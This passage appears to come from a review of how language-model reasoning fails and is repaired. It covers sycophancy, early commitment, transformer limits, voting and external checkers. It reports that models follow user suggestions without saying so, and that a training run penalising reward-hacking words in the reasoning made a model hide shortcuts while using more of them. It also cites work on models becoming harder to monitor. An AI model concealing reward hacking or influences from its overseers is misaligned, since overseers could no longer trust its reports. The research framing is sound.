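The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Duszenko's classifiers distinguished sycophantic from correct reasoning with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78 per cent at the anchor. Guessing would score 50. In three of the four models, more than half of the advantage over guessing was present before the reasoning began. The fourth, based on Llama, rose from 55 per cent, near chance, to 73. Mirtaheri and Belkin also used a more flexible kind of classifier, which outperformed simple ones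 on their data, so Duszenko's may have missed part of the early signal.

Feng and colleagues' results suggest how trained tendencies and early commitment combine. When the prompt suggested an answer, their models already leaned towards it before writing the first word, and the reasoning then strengthened or reversed that leaning. The early leaning probably determines the final answer more often when a question needs little working, as in Cox and colleagues' tests, and when the hint is blunt. The reasoning has more influence when a long conversation only gently favours the wrong answer.

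Generating many complete responses to the same prompt would test whether the prompt determines the answer more directly than a classifier can. If nearly all the responses agree with the user, the prompt determines the answer, but if they are split, the answer depends on what the model happens to write.

### Committed and persistent failures

Reasoning can also go wrong early or late when nobody has suggested an answer. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to look for the difference between early and late errors. Some companies provide these probabilities even when they keep a model's weights private. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty over the first 128 tokens of its reasoning, over longer stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole text. A classifier used the measurements from each stretch to predict whether the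 final answer would be wrong.

In a pattern called committed failure, the model's uncertainty during some early stretch of the text predicts errors better than its uncertainty over the whole text. The model has apparently settled on a wrong path, and later variations in its uncertainty only make the prediction less accurate. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and uncertainty over the whole text predicts errors best. Predictions based on this distinction held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

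The distinction matters when someone samples several answers and trusts the most common one, because a model that commits early may give the same wrong answer every time. But Thoria and colleagues classified each combination of model and benchmark as a whole, so a single wrong answer may not follow the pattern of its group. They also compared the full text with the best of several early stretches, which makes it easier for an early stretch to score higher by chance. Token probabilities can suggest when a model settled on its answer, but not whether training or the order of writing led to that answer.

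### What can a transcript reveal?

A model's written reasoning can leave out both the influence of a user's suggestion and the model's recovery from it, which can mislead a developer trying to find out why the model failed. At the end of reasoning that never mentioned the suggestion, Mirtaheri and Belkin's classifiers could still distinguish models that had switched to the suggested answer from models that would have chosen it anyway. They did this better than GPT-5 nano did from the text. In Feng and colleagues' models, the text rarely contained an explicit correction when the internal preference moved away from the user's answer.

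Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and the process behind its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and contributed to no released model.

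During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the transcripts for mentions of shortcuts would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

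In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty is what made it stop mentioning them. The run concerned shortcuts, not sycophancy, but a penalty on phrases such as "the user thinks it is 418" could plausibly have the same effect, and the model might stop mentioning the suggestion but still follow it.

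The reasoning transcripts of two models are comparable only if neither model was penalised in training for what it wrote there. Even then, a transcript is more useful for forming a diagnosis than for confirming one. If the reasoning seems to shift towards a number the user suggested, the developer can check by running the model again without the suggestion, or from just before a suspicious sentence.

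### Which remedy suits which pattern?

The first remedy for errors that snowball from a hasty answer is to ask the model for its reasoning before its answer, which removed most of the errors in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They also suggest training models on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by an admission and a correction. These examples should probably come from the model's own mistakes, since Wu and colleagues found that practice on artificial errors did little to improve self-correction.

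When the model strongly favours an answer before it reasons, a longer chain of thought may only defend that answer at greater length, as it usually did with the car wash problem. If the preference comes from a hint, the simplest remedy is to remove the hint from the prompt. Where that isn't possible, training has to change the model's initial preference. Consistency training is meant to do this, but it can't help with the car wash problem, which the model gets wrong even without a hint. Correcting that error requires training on problems in which the obvious answer overlooks a necessary condition.

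When agreement builds up during the reasoning, there is time to intervene. Duszenko proposes monitoring internal states and regenerating the text from the point where an anchor appears, which would usually be early enough to save most of the reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that this improves the final answers, and a monitor that wrongly flagged sound reasoning as sycophancy would make the model discard it. Developers could also use reinforcement learning on questions that include wrong suggestions, rewarding the model for reaching the right answer. Google's experience is a reason to base that reward only on the answer, not on the wording of the reasoning.

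## What do reasoning steps, repeated attempts and outside checking repair?

Writing out intermediate steps can overcome an architectural limit by letting a model do more work in sequence than its layers allow in one pass. Taking the most common of several answers removes random slips, but not the errors that a model makes nearly every time. An outside checker can catch errors from any source, as long as it doesn't share the model's fault.

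### How much can a model compute in one pass?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position at once, but the layers run one after another. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Suppose a prompt describes five numbered cups in a row, lists a series of swaps, such as "swap the first and the fourth", and asks the model for the final order. A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after every swap. Computer scientists call such a procedure a finite-state machine, because it is always in one of a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible orders) and each input moves it from one state to another.

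Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that everything a standard transformer can compute in one pass lies in a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is. The five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, no fixed transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length, however it is trained. But this limit rests on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) say in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length.

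The theorem also has little bearing on short lists. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so the number of swaps each result covers doubles every round. Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps and twenty cover more than a million. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for graph search, where the distance a network can look ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers. A model with dozens of layers that fails on 30 swaps may not have learned the pairing method, though *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) attributes models' poor results on multistep tasks to the one-pass limit.

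Adding a list of numbers is easier than tracking the cups and is in TC⁰. The theorem therefore can't explain why the models that Sinha and colleagues tested could add no more than six numbers without written reasoning.

### What do written steps add?

A model can get around the limit by writing down the order of the cups after every swap. Each pass then only has to find the latest order and apply the next swap to it. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it is allowed to write, and later work tightened the result for cases with very few steps.

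| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For a list of 1,000 swaps, ten written steps would add almost nothing in theory, while 1,000 would be enough.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step, including the symbol written and the direction the machine moved, so later passes can search the text as a memory. To recover the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past movements, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it left.

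These results assume idealised attention, a slightly modified network, and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a fixed number of bits of precision and few or no written steps, a transformer can't even determine whether most of the digits in a long binary string are ones. Real models have fixed precision, so the table describes what written steps make possible under these assumptions, not what a particular model can do.

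Written steps also make a task easier to learn. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares training on complete chains of reasoning with training on final answers alone. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the chains if the model trains on complete chains, but it can grow in proportion to the length if the model sees only final answers. A 1,000-step task may then need up to 100 times as many examples as a 10-step one. The theorems don't account for training time.

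When a model fails without written steps, it is therefore hard to tell whether it couldn't compute the answer or hadn't learned how. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 per cent of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with intermediate steps, but 5.2 per cent after fine-tuning without them. The paper attributes the drop to the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass. But removing the steps also removed most of the information in each training example, which could have lowered the score even if one pass was enough to solve the problems.

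### Harder problems without visible working

Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. One of its tests measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

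Much of a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to come from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do this better when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss in next-token training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Models with lower perplexity are often larger, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better use of the same number of layers.

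OpenAI also found that some changes to the architecture help. One possible change is to send each token through the same layers several times, as Astra reportedly does. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a small open model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Looping gives the network more sequential steps per pass without adding weights, but three is still a fixed number, so the theoretical limit remains.

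### Does longer reasoning correct a biased judgement?

A longer chain of thought should help most when a problem needs more steps. There is less reason to expect it to help when a model has all the information it needs but gives too much weight to irrelevant details.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on 30 management decisions, five for each of six cognitive biases. Every decision came in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. The bias score was the shift in the average answer between versions, divided by the scale's range. If an irrelevant number moves the average from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. Seven models from four families gave 12,350 responses.

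The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that didn't reason. Their scores were 0.031 further from zero on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using more reasoning tokens did not reliably reduce bias in any of them. The average score for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, was 0.16. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score on all five anchoring questions, but the average drop was only 0.015, which was also not significant.

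Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 at that limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero. The experiment therefore tested mostly short reasoning, and five questions per bias are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result makes sense if the biases come largely from the base model, as Itzhak and colleagues' experiment suggested, because the model's reasoning would then draw on the same tendencies as its first guess.

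A model can also repeat its initial wrong answer after reasoning. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then again after reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it repeated 26 per cent of its initial wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from about 48 to 71 per cent. On MuSR, which consists of puzzles set in short stories, it repeated 62 per cent of its initial wrong answers, and its accuracy rose only from 58 to 60 per cent. MuSR's questions have fewer options, so even a model that ignored its first answer would repeat more of its errors there by chance.

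Reasoning also helps less with errors in perception. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. They report that the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text. This is probably because a model that misreads an image reasons from the misreading, and a longer chain of thought doesn't help it see the image more accurately.

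### Can a model check itself?

Self-checking works better on some errors than others. Checking in a new conversation helps with errors a model makes when justifying what it has already written. In the snowballing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when it saw them in a new conversation, without its earlier answer.

Shen and Yao found much worse results when a model had to judge its own complete reasoning. They took questions on which Qwen3-8B had favoured one answer partway through and finished with another, and asked the model to choose between the two. It chose the later answer more than 95 per cent of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model never chose it on MuSR and chose it in 6.7 per cent of cases on MMLU-Pro.

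Length appears to be part of the problem. Three other models that read both lines of reasoning in full also chose the final answer in more than 90 per cent of cases. When they read two summaries of similar length instead, the share fell to 70 per cent on MuSR and 62 per cent on MMLU-Pro. But the summaries hardly improved their accuracy on MuSR and lowered it on MMLU-Pro, so reducing the preference for longer reasoning did not make the models good judges. Checking a single claim without the argument that led to it is probably more useful than rereading the whole answer.

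### When does voting help?

Majority voting has a model answer the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. If each of three attempts is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

A majority vote over three attempts would raise accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent if the attempts' errors were independent. If the three attempts always shared the same errors, accuracy would stay at 80 per cent.

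An average of 80 per cent can hide very different patterns, as this example with yes/no questions shows.

| How the model reaches 80% | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 89.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Always right on half, right 60% of the time on the rest | 82.4% | Nearly 100% |
| Always right on four-fifths, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% |
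| Always right on two-thirds, right 40% of the time on the rest | 78.4% | About 67% |

In the last row, voting makes results worse because the wrong answer is more common than the right one on a third of the questions. On those questions, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if the model usually gets the question wrong. Shen and Yao express this as a margin:

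$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer and $\kappa$ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong one. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, the margin is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the right answer will win given enough votes. If all its errors fall on one option, the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

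Shen and Yao measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer by sampling 20 answers to each question and examining the questions where the majority answer was wrong. On many of these questions, every wrong attempt gave the same answer. Some agreement was inevitable, because a wrong answer needs repeated votes to win. But the wrong answers from larger models and models built for reasoning were more concentrated, so voting may help less as models improve.

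Different models might share fewer errors than copies of the same model. Shen and Yao took questions on which Qwen3-8B had changed its answer while reasoning, and gave them either to three fresh copies of Qwen3-8B or to three different models. The mixed panel's answers led to the right result on 54 to 56 per cent of the questions from three datasets, compared with 51, 19 and 25 per cent for the copies. This fits the idea that copies share errors, but some of the difference must come from the mixed panel's greater ability, because it included much larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the questions were ones that Qwen3-8B found difficult.

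Voting mainly repairs errors that depend on chance, such as a slip in copying a digit or an unlucky first token. It does not correct a trained tendency that appears in most attempts. If a model agrees 70 per cent of the time with a user who wrongly says that 17 × 24 is 418, a majority vote over many attempts will almost always produce 418.

### Erasing an uncertain step

A model that notices an error can write a correction, but the error normally stays in its context. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that can delete and rewrite parts of their reasoning. The method divides the reasoning into segments and measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens in each one. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program erases the segment and the model writes a new one from the same starting point. The threshold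 rises after each deletion, and after a maximum number of tries the program keeps the latest version.

The method was used to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared with four other forms of reinforcement learning on seven mathematics benchmarks. It had the highest average accuracy on every benchmark, beating the best alternative by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points. On AIME 2025, a hard competition, the smaller model averaged 43.3 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for the best alternative. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts did not consistently increase. On AIME 2024, the larger model solved 76.7 per cent of the problems this way, while one alternative reached 83.3 per cent.

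So the method mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. This would be expected if deletion keeps a bad step from causing later errors, in which case the repaired errors would be generation errors. However, Wang and colleagues also changed how training divides reward among segments, so these scores don't show how much deletion contributed. A trigger based on uncertainty also misses errors the model makes confidently.

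Deletion may not always be necessary. Reasoning models resisted their own earlier wrong totals in the running-sum experiment, although this may be because the software removed their old reasoning.

### A million small steps

Splitting a long task into short ones keeps earlier mistakes and irrelevant text out of the context. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) combined this with voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs require $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

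Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt gave the current arrangement, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The system sampled answers until one led all the others by a set number of votes. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

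$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The table shows what this means for a million-step puzzle if the model is right 99 per cent of the time at each step.

| Required lead | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of completing every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 votes | About 1 in 10,000 | Practically 0 |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a million | 34% |
| 4 votes | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

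Each additional vote by which the winning answer must lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. The system corrects errors before they can affect the next step, so long outputs need not fail, contrary to LeCun's prediction.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent and the model is usually right at every step. If the model reliably got even one arrangement of the puzzle wrong, the run would fail. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the rule for solving the puzzle, so it never had to plan. Most long tasks require working out the steps first, and voting on each step can't fix a bad plan.

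### Proofs that a computer checks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

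Nobody could trust a text of that length without a checker. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects a proof that contains an invalid step, so the model or its user can find the fault and try again.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, while a proof checker can identify a valid proof that appears just once. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some step in 1 per cent of its attempts. A vote would almost certainly miss it if the failed attempts agreed. With a checker, the chance of finding it within 300 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. The checker also rejects a faulty attempt whether the fault came from training, an unlucky token or too little computation.

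Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The larger limitation is that few everyday questions have a formal statement, so no program can prove, for example, whether a user was right to end a friendship.

Simpler tools can check part of an answer. A calculator can compute 17 × 24, and a program can track the cups through any number of swaps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tries to derive from the theoretical limits on transformers a practical threshold for reasoning depth, beyond which a model should hand the work to a tool.

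### When the checker has the same fault

Where no formal checker is available, developers often use a second language model to check the first one's answers. How much this helps depends on how many of the first model's errors the second detects. Suppose the first model is right 80 per cent of the time and the checker approves 95 per cent of its right answers.

| The checker | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
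|---|---|---|
| Shares none of the model's errors | 10% | 97% |
| Shares half of them | 55% | 87% |
| Shares all of them | 100% | 79% |

In the middle row, the checker approves every error it shares with the model and 10 per cent of the model's other errors. In the last row, the approved answers are slightly less accurate than the model's unchecked answers, because the checker rejects some right answers and no wrong ones.

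Sycophancy is probably a fault that reward models and language models share. On prompts where a reward model favours agreement, it gives high scores to the agreeable errors that the language model has learned to make. Shapira and colleagues found that using the reward model to choose among answers to such prompts makes these errors more common.

A checker from another company may share the biases of the model it checks. In Kraishan's experiment, an irrelevant number shifted the answers of all seven models towards it, even though the models came from four developers, so a vote among them would probably have kept the bias. Models from different companies train on much of the same public text, and some also train on each other's answers.

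The checker's prompt can also introduce a shared error. Shen and Yao argue that showing a model a proposed answer moves it towards that answer, right or wrong. Their own method consulted other models only on disputed questions and hid all earlier answers from them. In their tests, it was about 1 percentage point more accurate on average than a panel whose members saw each other's answers before a final vote. Hiding the proposed answer should also help against deference. For example, someone who wants a second model to check the multiplication can ask it for 17 × 24 without mentioning that the user thinks it is 418.
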